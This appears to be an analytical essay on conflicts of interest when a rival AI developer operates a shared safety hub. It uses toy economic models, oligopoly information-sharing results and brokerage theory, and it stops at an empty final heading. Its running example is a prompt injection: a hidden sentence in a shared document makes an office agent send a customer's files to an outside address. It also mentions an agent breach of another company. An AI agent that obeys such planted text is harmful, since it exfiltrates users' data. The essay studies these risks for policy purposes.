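# Conflicts of interest in shared AI safety evaluation and incident-reporting hubs

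## What a shared safety hub does and when its operator has a conflict of interest

A shared safety hub is a body or channel that collects safety information from several organisations and passes some of it on. In AI, the information might concern an agent that broke into a computer system during a test, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards, or an evaluation in which a model did something its developer had not expected. The hub's members are the organisations that give it information, receive information from it, or both. Its operator is whoever runs it and decides what to pass on, to whom and when.

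Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have well-established systems for reporting incidents, and AI firms are now building their own. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some information about dangers under a voluntary agreement of March 2025, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the association to which all six belong. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other firms drafted. Some hubs have an operator, founder or owner that sells products in the same market as the members. Such a competing operator will eventually hold information that a rival needs, and it is far from certain that the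 rival will get it.

### The path of one report

In a hypothetical case, developer A runs a hub and developer B is a member. Both sell office agents, which are AI systems that read a customer's mail and files and act on them. A security researcher finds that one sentence hidden in a shared document makes B's agent send files to an outside address. She doesn't know whom to contact at B, so she reports it through the hub's form.

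Her confusion is realistic. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities, distinguishes five roles: the finder of a flaw, the reporter, the vendor whose product has it, the deployer who must install the repair, and the coordinator who helps the others work together. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and CERT/CC expressly allows that a vendor may also be a coordinator. In these terms, A is both the coordinator for B's flaw and the vendor of a competing product.

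A has discretion from the moment it collects reports, because it wrote the form and set its scope. Longpre and colleagues found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but of these details most forms collect only the model's name. A badly designed form can therefore leave B with a report it can't act on, even if no one at A means B harm.

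The next step is checking, which CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* lists as validation and prioritisation. A's staff try to reproduce the attack and decide how urgent it is. They may spend an hour or a fortnight on this, and they may rate the flaw as serious or as minor because it depends on unusual settings. Doing this job properly also teaches them a good deal about how B's agent works.

Then A decides whom to tell. B is the obvious recipient, but others may be affected too. A third member may have built its own product on B's model, B's customers may already be losing files, and the same hidden sentence may work on other firms' agents, including A's. Longpre and colleagues call a weakness that can affect many systems at once a universal flaw, and they point out that the person who finds one currently has to notify every affected firm herself.

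The last step is forwarding, where A chooses the day and the level of detail. B's engineers can reproduce the attack within minutes if A sends the hidden sentence itself, but they have to search for the problem themselves if A sends only a note that there is "an issue with untrusted documents".

In what follows, "withholding" means not passing on information that the hub's purpose requires the operator to pass on, and it includes delaying that information or removing useful detail. A doesn't need to lie to do this, because there is a respectable, and sometimes true, reason for every late or less detailed version of the report, such as that the team wanted confirmation or didn't want a working attack to circulate.

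Longpre and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 channels coordinate with other organisations in some way, but they saw little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. They attribute this partly to competitive incentives. The evidence is only suggestive, because they compared forms and policies and did not count reports that should have been shared but weren't. It also concerns companies that never promised to share the reports they receive with rivals, whereas a hub exists to pass reports on.

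### What hubs carry

The researcher's report describes a vulnerability, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. If someone then tries the trick on a real customer and a filter blocks the outgoing files, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the files get out, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both near misses and harm events as incidents, while other writers use the word only for actual harm.

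Hubs may also carry evaluation results and threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). OpenAI and Anthropic would build up evaluation results about each other under the mutual-testing agreement described in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and depends heavily on trust. Participants do it before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority after an event has crossed a defined threshold. It normally goes one way and is usually required by law. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, with the affected developer in charge. In the running example, the hub does information sharing, B's engineers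 do incident response, and incident reporting law determines whether B must also notify an authority.

Conflicts of interest are much more likely in voluntary reporting, where the operator receiving the reports may be a competitor. Legally mandated reports go to an authority, which doesn't sell office agents.

People disagree about how large that voluntary part should be, particularly whether it should include near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, since broad mandatory triggers could discourage firms from sharing early warnings. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that governments make near-miss reporting compulsory and ensure that lessons reach the whole industry. Its main example is the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. California officials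 said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The Forum's preference deserves some caution because its members are the firms that would carry the extra duty. But its argument has some merit. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. If reporting near misses stays voluntary, much of what AI firms could learn from one another will pass through hubs, so the conduct of hub operators will matter more.

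The Forum sorts the information its members share into vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern. To understand conflicts of interest, it is more useful to sort that information by who needs it and who could profit from it.

A **common threat** is a danger to all members from outside, such as an attacker's methods. A bill before the US Congress mostly covers information about threats of this kind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the bill would give AI companies a narrow exemption from antitrust law to share information on cyber and biological threats, attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, and loss of control over AI systems. Loss of control fits the definition less well, because the danger may begin inside one firm's own model.

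A **rival-specific flaw** is a weakness in one member's system that the member needs to know about and its competitors could gain from. Competitors gain if the member doesn't learn of the flaw, and they may also gain if everyone hears of it before the member has repaired it.

**Information about capabilities** concerns what a model can do. If a test shows that B's unreleased model finds security holes unusually fast, the result is a useful warning for people who defend computer networks, but A also learns from it how far along B is.

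A report can move from one of these kinds to another. If the hidden sentence also works on A's agent, the researcher has found a danger to several members, and A has its own reason to want the method understood and blocked. But A runs that check, so nobody else knows which kind of report this is until A tells them.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), describes a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor. The secondary interest is typically money, and wanting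 it is usually fine as long as it doesn't outweigh the primary interest in professional decisions.

A hub operator's primary interest is getting safety information to the members who need it. A's secondary interest is selling its own agent. A has a conflict of interest, whatever its character, because this secondary interest could sway the judgement that its role requires, whether or not it does.

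Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, is an actual distortion of judgement. A's engineers might underrate the researcher's report because they distrust outsiders' methods in general, which would be bias without any private interest behind it. They might also handle the report fairly and still have a conflict of interest.

Ordinary rivalry also falls outside the definition. If A ran no hub and its engineers happened to find B's flaw in their own laboratory, their silence might be shabby, and other rules might forbid it. But A would have no conflict of interest, because without the hub nobody would have entrusted it with a judgement on B's behalf that its private interest could interfere with.

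Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, insists on distinguishing a conflict of interest from proven misconduct. When a private interest has actually distorted the decision, he calls it "the victory of the wrong interest", a different offence that may involve negligence or dishonesty. Saying that A has a conflict of interest therefore doesn't accuse it of anything.

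Thompson argues that the people a decision affects usually can't assess its motives or quality, and that people competent to assess it may only manage to do so after the damage. This answers operators who will object that people should judge them on their record. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* adds that the motives behind institutional decisions are usually even harder to discern than those of individuals, and that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. The argument is stronger for hubs than for medicine, because a patient can at least see her prescription, while B can't evaluate a warning that it never received and doesn't know to ask for.

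Conflict-of-interest rules can be too strict. Harvard's Ash Center reports an example from Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung, in which an education economist could not work on federal student loan policy because she had a student loan, as tens of millions of Americans do. Under a standard that strict, nobody could run a hub, since everyone competent to run one has some stake in AI.

Thompson therefore treats conflicts as a matter of degree. Undue influence is more likely when the private interest is larger, the tie is longer and closer, and the decision maker has more discretion. The harm is more serious when the primary interest is more important, the consequences reach further, and nobody independent reviews the decision. A's conflict is serious by most of these criteria. It competes with B every day, it has discretion at every stage from the form to the forwarding, and in the case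 described nobody independent reviews its decisions. But Thompson accepts that some conflicts are worth tolerating when the conflicted party has expertise that is essential to the work. A developer that has spent years defending its own agents may well be better at checking the researcher's report than a neutral body with no engineers.

### The harms to keep apart

A competing operator could do damage in four ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

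The operator may withhold. In the example, B hears late, hears too little, or never hears at all.

A may distort information or present it selectively. It could forward every report but rate B's flaws as severe and its own as minor, or fill the hub's quarterly bulletin with B's failures. A could also tell too many people about a flaw too early. If it warns B's customers before B has a fix, B may lose them even though A withheld nothing. A could give a plausible safety reason for this too.

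A hub's operator may use members' reports to improve its own products. The Frontier Model Forum tries to limit this among its members by restricting the use of shared information to nine categories, all tied to safety and security. The restriction bars one member's sales staff from telling a customer about another member's flaw. Its effect on subtler cases is less clear, because one permitted use is to inform safe model development, including the generation of training data to close known safety gaps. An agent that resists hidden instructions is both safer and easier to sell. If one member uses another's report to fix its own product first, users benefit, but the member that reported the problem is left at a disadvantage.

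Finally, members may stop reporting because they fear any of the above, even if A does nothing wrong. The Forum holds that information sharing quickly loses value when participants fear a competitive disadvantage.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by the former UN official and pilot Gabriel Accascina, gives a first-hand account of the opposite situation. He once strayed into restricted airspace after a garbled radio call, and he reported himself to the scheme that NASA runs for American aviation because, he writes, NASA had neither enforcement powers nor a commercial stake in the outcome. He adds that prompt filing gave him limited immunity, and a reader's comment under the essay suggests that this is the real reason pilots file. One pilot's recollection isn't enough to show which motive matters more. The answer is important for SAFE because it has no formal legal protection for firms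 that disclose, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes, and would have to rely more on trust.

### Three borderline operators

The first case is a non-profit funded by its members' fees. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on might come close to this. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wrote that most of the money would likely have to come from industry. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three firms want to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

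A non-profit of this kind sells no models, so it is not a competing operator. But it does have a secondary interest in next year's fees, and by Thompson's test the conflict grows as its funding depends on fewer members. A would be tempted to fail B because B is a rival, while the non-profit would be tempted to go easy on whichever member pays most and to neglect firms that pay little or don't belong. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has his own interest because he competes with them, but he could still be right about which firms would be left out.

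An evaluator hired by the developer it tests also has a conflict of interest, because it has a secondary interest in winning the next contract. Spevick raises a similar worry about medicine, where industry sponsors might come to set the research agenda. For an AI evaluator, that agenda includes which tests to run. By Thompson's measure of the tie, a contract that renews every year is worse than a single commission. The evaluator operates a hub, in the sense used here, only if it collects results from several developers and passes some of them on. It would then be tempted to protect its client by keeping bad results from everyone else. B, as the client, would probably get its warning, but the other members might not.

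The definition is less satisfying when a government body runs the hub. Suppose that the law charges this body with both protecting safety and promoting its national industry, and that B is foreign. Neither duty is a private interest, so the National Academies would call this a conflict of obligation: two legitimate duties require different actions, and nobody can say in advance which should prevail. An official who hopes for a job at a domestic developer has an ordinary conflict of interest, but the body as a whole does not. B may still wait as long for its warning as it would have waited for one from A. Rules about private financial interests would not help B in that case, because the body's own mandate causes the delay.

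## When a competing operator gains by passing a warning on

The argument against letting a competitor run a hub has three premises. Developer A, the operator, gains when developer B fails, because some of B's customers move to A. A can withhold a warning without anyone noticing. A loses less from B's failure than it gains. If all of this is true and A cares only about money, it will withhold the researcher's report about B's office agent.

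The conclusion follows from the premises, but every premise depends on amounts that vary from case to case. If few customers would move, or if a scandal at B would frighten off A's customers too, A may make more money by being honest. A small model helps show when honesty becomes the more profitable choice.

### One decision

The model is illustrative, uses invented numbers, and covers a single decision. A holds a warning that B needs. If A forwards it, B repairs the flaw in time and A bears only the cost of forwarding, k, which includes staff time and legal review. If A keeps quiet, B comes to harm with probability h. A then gains g in profit from B's lost customers but loses s, for instance because some buyers stop trusting office agents altogether. If someone finds out after the harm that A knew, which happens with probability q, A loses a further r through lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

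On average, silence is worth h(g − s − qr) to A, and forwarding is worth −k. A therefore forwards the warning if

h(s + qr) > hg + k

The left side is A's expected loss from staying silent, and the right side is its expected gain, including what it saves by not forwarding the warning.

Let h be 0.2 and, in millions of dollars, let s be 30, r 100, g 50 and k 0.5. If q is 0.1, the left side is 0.2 × (30 + 10) = 8 and the right side is 10 + 0.5 = 10.5, so A withholds. If q is 0.3, the left side rises to 12 and A forwards. The tipping point comes from setting the two sides equal:

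q = (g − s + k/h) / r = (50 − 30 + 2.5) / 100 = 0.225

A has the same conflict of interest at q = 0.1 and at q = 0.3. An operator in A's position but with nothing to gain from B's failure (g = 0) would forward the warning at either value, because even at q = 0.1 it would compare 8 with 0.5.

The chance of harm, h, has little effect on the tipping point unless it is very small. It appears in the last formula only through k/h, because a more dangerous flaw raises both A's expected gain and its expected loss. Raising h from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the tipping point only from 0.225 to about 0.206. At h = 0.01, however, the tipping point is 0.7, mostly because forwarding hardly seems worth the paperwork. A hub could therefore lose many early warnings even if no operator is trying to harm a rival.

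The inequality leaves out A's third option of sending B a vague note. Suppose a note with no working example lowers the chance of harm only from 0.2 to 0.15, but cuts to 0.02 the chance that anyone can later show A held something back. The note is then worth 0.15 × (50 − 30 − 2) − 0.5 = 2.2 million to A. At q = 0.3, full forwarding is worth −0.5 million and silence −2 million, so A sends the vague note. If members can check only whether A sent something, they may get more vague notes but no additional useful warnings.

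### How far the premises hold

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) state in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that when a firm loses sales after a breach, its competitor picks up some of them, and that this alone gives the competitor a reason not to share information that would have prevented the breach. They then assume this effect away to study less obvious obstacles to sharing, so their paper does not test it.

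The size of A's gain depends on what B's customers do. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, distinguish loyal customers, who buy from their usual firm or not at all, from switchers, who will take the competing product. When news of a breach gets out, the firm loses some of both, but its competitor gains only switchers. Businesses that have connected years of mail and files to B's agent might be slow to switch. B may also cut its prices to win customers back, and A would then have to cut its own. So g is likely to be well below B's total loss, though it can still be large.

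Whether A can withhold the warning unnoticed depends on who else knows that A has it. In some models of disclosure, rivals can infer what a silent firm is hiding. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, describe firms that can prove their costs and want rivals to think those costs are low. The firm with the lowest costs proves them. The firm with the next lowest must then do the same, or rivals will assume its costs are higher than they are, and so on until every firm has revealed its costs. This process can fail if rivals don't know whether a firm has the information, because a silent firm may then have nothing to disclose.

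Hub members are in that position, since in most weeks A may have nothing to send B. Outsiders can't check much either. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) found very few public details about how the Frontier Model Forum's members share information. In the running example, though, the researcher knows she filed a report, and she may ask why if B's agent still leaks files three months later. A would be much less likely to be caught hiding a flaw that its own staff found in a test for the hub.

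The third premise is the hardest to judge in general, because it compares A's gain with damage that may spread through the whole industry. Customers may blame B, or they may decide that no AI system should read their mail. Felstead allows that developers have some profit motive for safety if the market demands it or if they fear costly regulation, but thinks that fierce competition may distort the calculation. He also argues that working together gives each laboratory a stake in the others' safety, which in the model means a larger s. This is plausible, but nobody has quantified the effect for AI developers, and a developer that expects to overtake B this year may not care much about the industry's reputation five years from now.

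Forwarding a warning takes staff time and may also raise legal worries, because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the fear is mistaken. If legal worries raise the cost of forwarding, k, from 0.5 to 5 million, the tipping point for q doubles from 0.225 to 0.45.

### Common threats and capability findings

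The model gives different answers for other kinds of information. In the table, amounts are in millions of dollars and r is always 100.

| Information that A holds | h | s | q | g | k | Expected cost of silence | Expected gain from silence | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in B's agent | 0.2 | 30 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 | 8 | 10.5 | Withhold |
| The same flaw, discovery more likely | 0.2 | 30 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 10.5 | Forward |
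| Attacker's method that works on everyone | 0.2 | 60 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 14 | 4.5 | Forward |
| Capability finding, in full | 0.05 | 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 | Withhold |
| Capability finding, without names | 0.05 | 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Forward |

For the common threat, s is higher and g is lower because an attack that works on every agent may put buyers off the whole product. A would forward this warning even if nobody could discover its silence, since the left side would still be 12. But this result depends on how buyers react, and A can block the method on its own systems before it tells anyone. If buyers then see that A's agent survived an attack that ruined B's, the first row's numbers apply again. A may also have learned of the method by being attacked, and forwarding the warning would then mean admitting that. Under the table's numbers, k would have to reach 10 million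 before the embarrassment of admitting this would stop A from forwarding the warning.

The capability finding is the test result on B's unreleased model. A third member, C, needs it because attackers may soon use such models on its networks, but A would rather keep it to itself while it plans its own launch. That raises k to 5 million, and the chance of discovery would have to reach 0.8 before A sent the full result. It would be easier to lower k. If A is allowed to tell C what such models can now do without saying whose model it tested, k falls and A forwards the finding. Removing detail from a flaw report is a way of withholding it, but here it may let the useful part reach C. This doesn't work if C needs the test details to protect itself.

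### Why members might leave

B also has to decide whether to report its own incidents to A. Suppose that B receives the hub's warnings only if it reports, that these warnings are worth 3 million a year to B, and that misuse of its reports would cost it 40 million. B then reports only if it thinks the yearly chance of misuse is below 3/40, or 7.5%.

One departure can also lead to others. Suppose five members each gain 1 million from every other member that reports, so each gains 4 million while all take part. If their expected losses from misuse are 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 million, the first member leaves because it expects to lose more than it gains. The others now gain only 3 million each, which isn't enough for the second member, and after it leaves they gain 2 million, which isn't enough for the third. This continues until nobody is left, although four of the five were content at the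 start and A never misused anything.

At least one firm has left a hub over a suspicion of this kind, even though the hub's operator was not a competitor. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 a security firm, NGSS, accused the government-sponsored CERT/CC of passing vulnerability information to third parties, including potential competitors of NGSS, and then cut ties with the centre. They do not establish whether the accusation was true.

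Making access depend on reporting keeps some members in a hub. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, a 2026 paper on markets where firms compete on output, shows that a firm that stays out avoids disclosing its own information but loses access to everyone else's. It loses more as more firms take part, so firms keep sharing under a wider range of conditions. This is a reason for a hub to grow quickly. However, the information in that model is about the market, and disclosing it doesn't expose a firm to the kind of damage a leaked security flaw could do.

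### What economists have proved about rivals and information

Economists have studied since the 1980s whether competitors would tell each other what they know. In the standard model, each firm decides whether to share its private signal about something uncertain, such as the strength of demand, before seeing that signal. The firms then receive their signals and compete. Whether they choose to share depends on what the information is about and on whether they compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition) or what to charge (Bertrand competition).

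Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, proved that firms share nothing when they choose output and are uncertain about demand, however closely their signals are correlated. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, studied two firms selling competing products and found that each does best to share information under price competition and withhold it under output competition, whatever the other does. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that both results reverse when each firm is uncertain about the other's costs instead of demand.

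| What the information is about | Firms choose output | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that all firms face | Conceal | Share |
| Each firm's own costs | Share | Conceal |

Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, reached the same two results for output competition among several firms.

A rough calculation shows why the answers differ. Suppose a firm competing on output sells 60 units in a good month and 20 in a bad one, and its rivals know which is coming. If good months come from strong demand, the rivals also expand in those months and push the price down by a dollar, which costs the firm $60. In bad months they cut back and the price rises by a dollar, which earns it $20. Sharing therefore costs the firm $20 a month on average. If good months come from the firm's own low costs, the rivals cut back in those months because they expect it to produce a lot.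 The effects on price reverse, and the firm gains $20 a month on average.

Under price competition, a firm wins customers when its rivals charge more. Suppose a change in rivals' prices moves ten customers, and the firm earns $6 per sale in a good month and $2 in a bad one. If it shares what it knows about demand, its rivals raise prices when demand is strong, which earns it an extra $60, and cut them when demand is weak, which costs it $20. It therefore gains by sharing. If it shares its costs, its rivals cut prices when those costs are low, because they expect it to charge less, and it loses $60. When its costs are high, they raise prices and it gains only $20, so it does better to conceal its costs. This calculation leaves out the firm's own adjustments, but the direction is right in all four cases.

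Raith (1996) built a general model that covers nearly all the earlier ones. As Currarini and Feri explain it, rivals can learn about the sharer's business from what it shares, which raises the sharer's expected profit. They can also learn about their own business, which raises the sharer's profit if firms tend to move their prices together and lowers it if one firm's expansion makes others cut back. The survey's profit formula doesn't cover price competition with unknown costs, where Gal-Or found that firms conceal their costs, because it has no term for how a firm's costs affect its gain from rivals' higher prices.

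B learns about its own business from a warning, so Raith's reasoning gives A some reason to forward it if the two compete on price. This deserves little weight, because a rival in these models uses the news to choose a better price or output, whereas B would use the warning to fix a flaw and keep customers A wants. It's also unclear whether AI developers compete on price or on output, since they post prices but build much of their computing capacity in advance.

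### Whether firms tell the truth

Most of this work assumes that a firm which agrees to share will share honestly, or that somebody can check. Gordon and colleagues discuss an exception, a 1993 paper by Ziv on firms that choose output and tell each other their costs. If nobody can verify the figures, each firm claims lower costs than it has so that the others will leave it more of the market. Ziv proposes charging higher fees to firms that report lower costs, which makes lying expensive. The firms can pay these fees to one another, which wastes less money. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, work out when unverifiable talk between two such firms can carry no information.

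A mediator can sometimes get competitors to share information honestly. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study firms that compete on price and report privately to a mediator, which then recommends a price to each. If the private information is about costs, no mediator can get the firms to report truthfully in a way that affects the outcome. If it is about demand, a mediator may succeed by rewarding honesty with information. Reporting weak demand hurts a firm because its rivals then charge less, but in return the mediator sometimes tells the firm when all the others have reported weak demand too. This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

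The mediator in that model has no stake in the market and commits to its rules in advance. A competing operator would probably do worse, because it has a stake and can't credibly commit to its rules unless somebody can enforce them. Safety reports have an advantage over cost figures because others can often check them. B can run the hidden sentence on its own agent and see whether the files leave, but it can't check A's claim that A found nothing or needed three weeks to confirm the attack. Silence and delay are therefore a bigger problem for a hub than invented reports.

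### Sharing security information

Gordon and colleagues model two firms that spend money on security and can share some of what they learn. If an outside body enforces sharing at no cost, both firms are better off because each gets protection it didn't pay for, but they may not be safer. In one example, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56. Its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%, but the saving is worth more to the firm than the added risk.

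If the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that each firm would spend 10 on security if it were alone, and that firm 2 shares half of its security information. If firm 1 shares nothing, firm 2 still spends 10, and firm 1 gets a benefit worth 5 and needs to spend only 5 itself. If firm 1 also shares half, firm 2 relies on that information and spends only 6.67, so firm 1 receives a benefit of only 3.33 and has to spend 6.67 to be equally safe. Both firms are better off spending 6.67 than the 10 they would spend without sharing, but each would save more by using the other's information without sharing its own.

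Firms in this model may fail to share information even though neither profits from the other's breach, as a competing operator might. The proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. In the forwarding model, that would add B's whole loss to s. But the remedy requires a hub that knows every member's risks and can measure every loss, which Gordon and colleagues assume.

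Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding customers and prices. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share about their own breaches, and then set prices. Sharing exposes a firm to leaks, but it also makes customers more confident in its competitor. The competitor can then charge more, which lets the first firm charge more too. As a result, when one firm shares more, the other has reason to do the same. Firms also share more when their products are closer substitutes, because they gain more from easing price competition. This holds provided that one firm's security spending doesn't draw away too many of the other's customers.

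This contradicts the natural assumption that the fiercest rivals will hide the most. It depends on sharing increasing customers' confidence in the competitor, and Gal-Or and Ghose show that if sharing reduces that confidence, neither firm shares anything. Their firms also share news of their own breaches, whereas A is deciding whether to share a weakness in B's product, and B may suffer badly if A does nothing. The price effect gives A a reason to want B to do well, but it has to outweigh the benefit to A of the customers it would win if B failed.

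### When repeated dealings keep an operator honest

The forwarding model has only one round, but A and B may deal with each other for years. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, model security sharing as a prisoner's dilemma among many firms, in which each does better by holding back although all would do better if everyone shared. They show that if the firms interact repeatedly and are patient enough, they can sustain sharing by making future cooperation depend on past conduct. The firms need some way to observe each other, but an imperfect public rating system or each firm's own rough monitoring is enough. Honest sharing can therefore last, but it isn't guaranteed, because a group in which nobody shares can also be stable.

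In the first example, A gains 2.5 million by withholding the warning, and there is a 2% chance (hq) that harm follows and someone discovers A's silence. The threat of expulsion from the hub will change A's decision only if A's future there is worth more than 2.5/0.02, or 125 million. Suppose that the hub brings A 2 million a month, ignoring interest. If A expects the hub to last another five years, its future there is worth 120 million and A withholds the warning, but if it expects six years, that future is worth 144 million and A forwards the warning. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide the whole market would count only 48 million, so it would withhold the warning.

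Withholding warnings repeatedly is also riskier than doing it once. If A withheld fifty warnings, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure, it would have about a 64% chance of being caught at least once. That risk should discourage routine withholding, but it does less to stop an operator that forwards everything for years, earns the members' trust and then withholds a single warning. With six years of membership at risk, A forwards the warning if B's lost customers are worth less than about 52 million to it, but still withholds it if they are worth 80 million.

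## What network research finds about brokers with their own stake

In the forwarding model, A stands between the researcher and B and decides what to pass on. Sociologists call a party in that position a broker. Some of the brokers they have studied had a stake in what happened to the people on either side, much as A does.

### Profiting from a gap

The researcher knows nobody at B, and nobody there knows she exists. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls a missing connection like this a structural hole. Anyone in contact with both sides hears things that neither can hear from the other, and can choose what to tell each side.

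Burt attributes the broker's advantage more to ideas than to secrecy. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he argued that people in the same group tend to think alike, so someone with contacts in several groups sees options that the others miss. At a large American electronics company, he found that pay, good evaluations, promotions and good ideas went disproportionately to managers whose contacts spanned structural holes. Able managers may simply be better at making contacts, so it isn't certain that the contacts caused their success. But if Burt is right, A would benefit from running the hub even if it forwarded every report the same day, because it would see how every member's agent fails.

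A broker can also profit by keeping the two sides apart. *Brokerage in Cross-Border Migration* lists three kinds of third party described by the sociologist Georg Simmel: the non-partisan who arbitrates, the *tertius gaudens* or "third party who enjoys", and the one who divides others in order to rule them. A would be a tertius gaudens if it used the researcher's report to fix its own agent and let B's go on leaking files. To divide and rule, A would have to stir up distrust between B and other members so that they all depended on the hub.

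David Obstfeld (2005) contrasted these with the *tertius iungens*, the third party who joins others together. A would act this way if it introduced the researcher to B's engineers and let them work together directly. It would lose control of that report but remain a broker, because the next researcher who knows nobody at B would still come to the hub.

The same operator can behave in all these ways, making an introduction one day and withholding information about another member's flaw the next. Halevy, Halali and Zlatev (2019), in *Brokerage and brokering*, therefore separate the position a broker occupies from what the broker does to other people's relationships, and note that the prevailing models concentrate on the position. *How Do Brokers Broker?* similarly notes that earlier research offered little evidence of how brokers handle information. Kwon et al. (2020), in *Network Brokerage*,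 reviewed 170 studies and found mixed results, with benefits that depended on many factors. This literature does not establish whether brokers generally withhold information.

### Five roles

Gould and Fernandez (1989) sorted brokers by which groups the broker and the two parties it connects belong to. In the table, developers, outside researchers and government agencies each form a group.

| Role | Who belongs to which group | AI example |
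|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All three belong to the same group | Developer A passes developer C's account of an attack to developer B |
| Consultant | Sender and recipient share a group, and the broker is an outsider | A government agency passes C's account to B |
| Gatekeeper | Broker and recipient share a group | A receives an outside researcher's report and decides whether B sees it |
| Representative | Sender and broker share a group | A passes C's incident report to a government agency |
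| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | A government agency passes an outside researcher's report to B |

A hub operator that competes with the developers it serves belongs to one of the groups it mediates between. It acts as a gatekeeper when it passes a researcher's report of a flaw to another developer, and as a coordinator when it passes information between two other developers.

Gould and Fernandez also devised measures of how often someone holds each role. The basic measure is a count. Suppose two researchers report to A, and A can pass their reports on to three other developers, B, C and D, where neither researcher knows anyone. A then holds 2 × 3 = 6 gatekeeper positions. If one of the researchers gets to know an engineer at B, A has five left.

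The count does not measure A's conflict of interest, however. A and B are in the same group because they sell the same product, so A might want B to fail, whereas in many settings people in the same group can be expected to want similar things. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If A and its customers form one group and B and its customers another, A becomes a liaison between the researcher and B, and so appears to be a neutral outsider. Anyone using this scheme to judge a hub also needs to know who competes with whom.

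### Influence and neutrality in US health policy

Fernandez and Gould (1994) then tested whether brokers gain influence. They used data on which organisations communicated with one another about US health policy to work out how often each organisation held each of the five roles. They measured influence by which organisations the others regarded as influential. They also took account of whether an organisation had taken public positions on policy questions.

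Some of the government bodies that acted as brokers gained influence only when they took no public position, probably because people speak more freely to an official who seems impartial than to one who has picked a side. If hub members behave the same way, they will be more guarded with A, which picked a side when it started selling an office agent.

But the finding is about government bodies, and people may expect more neutrality from them than from a company. Interest groups exist to take sides, and they also act as brokers. *Brokering Health Policy* (Heaney, 2005) examined how they broker changes in US health policy through informal contacts, coalitions and political parties. An openly partisan organisation can evidently be a useful go-between, perhaps because everyone knows how to discount what it tells them.

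Reputed influence is also hard to measure. Scott (2010), writing about lobbying, points out that organisations with a reputation for influence may be chosen more often to lead coalitions and quoted more often by journalists, which adds to their reputation. An organisation's score may therefore partly reflect its earlier reputation.

More importantly for hubs, Fernandez and Gould did not measure whether agencies withheld information. An agency could have withheld half of what it knew and still had an excellent reputation, or passed everything on and lost its standing because it had backed a bill. Their result is relevant to whether members will trust A enough to keep reporting to it, but hardly relevant to whether A will forward the researcher's report.

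### Investors who back rivals

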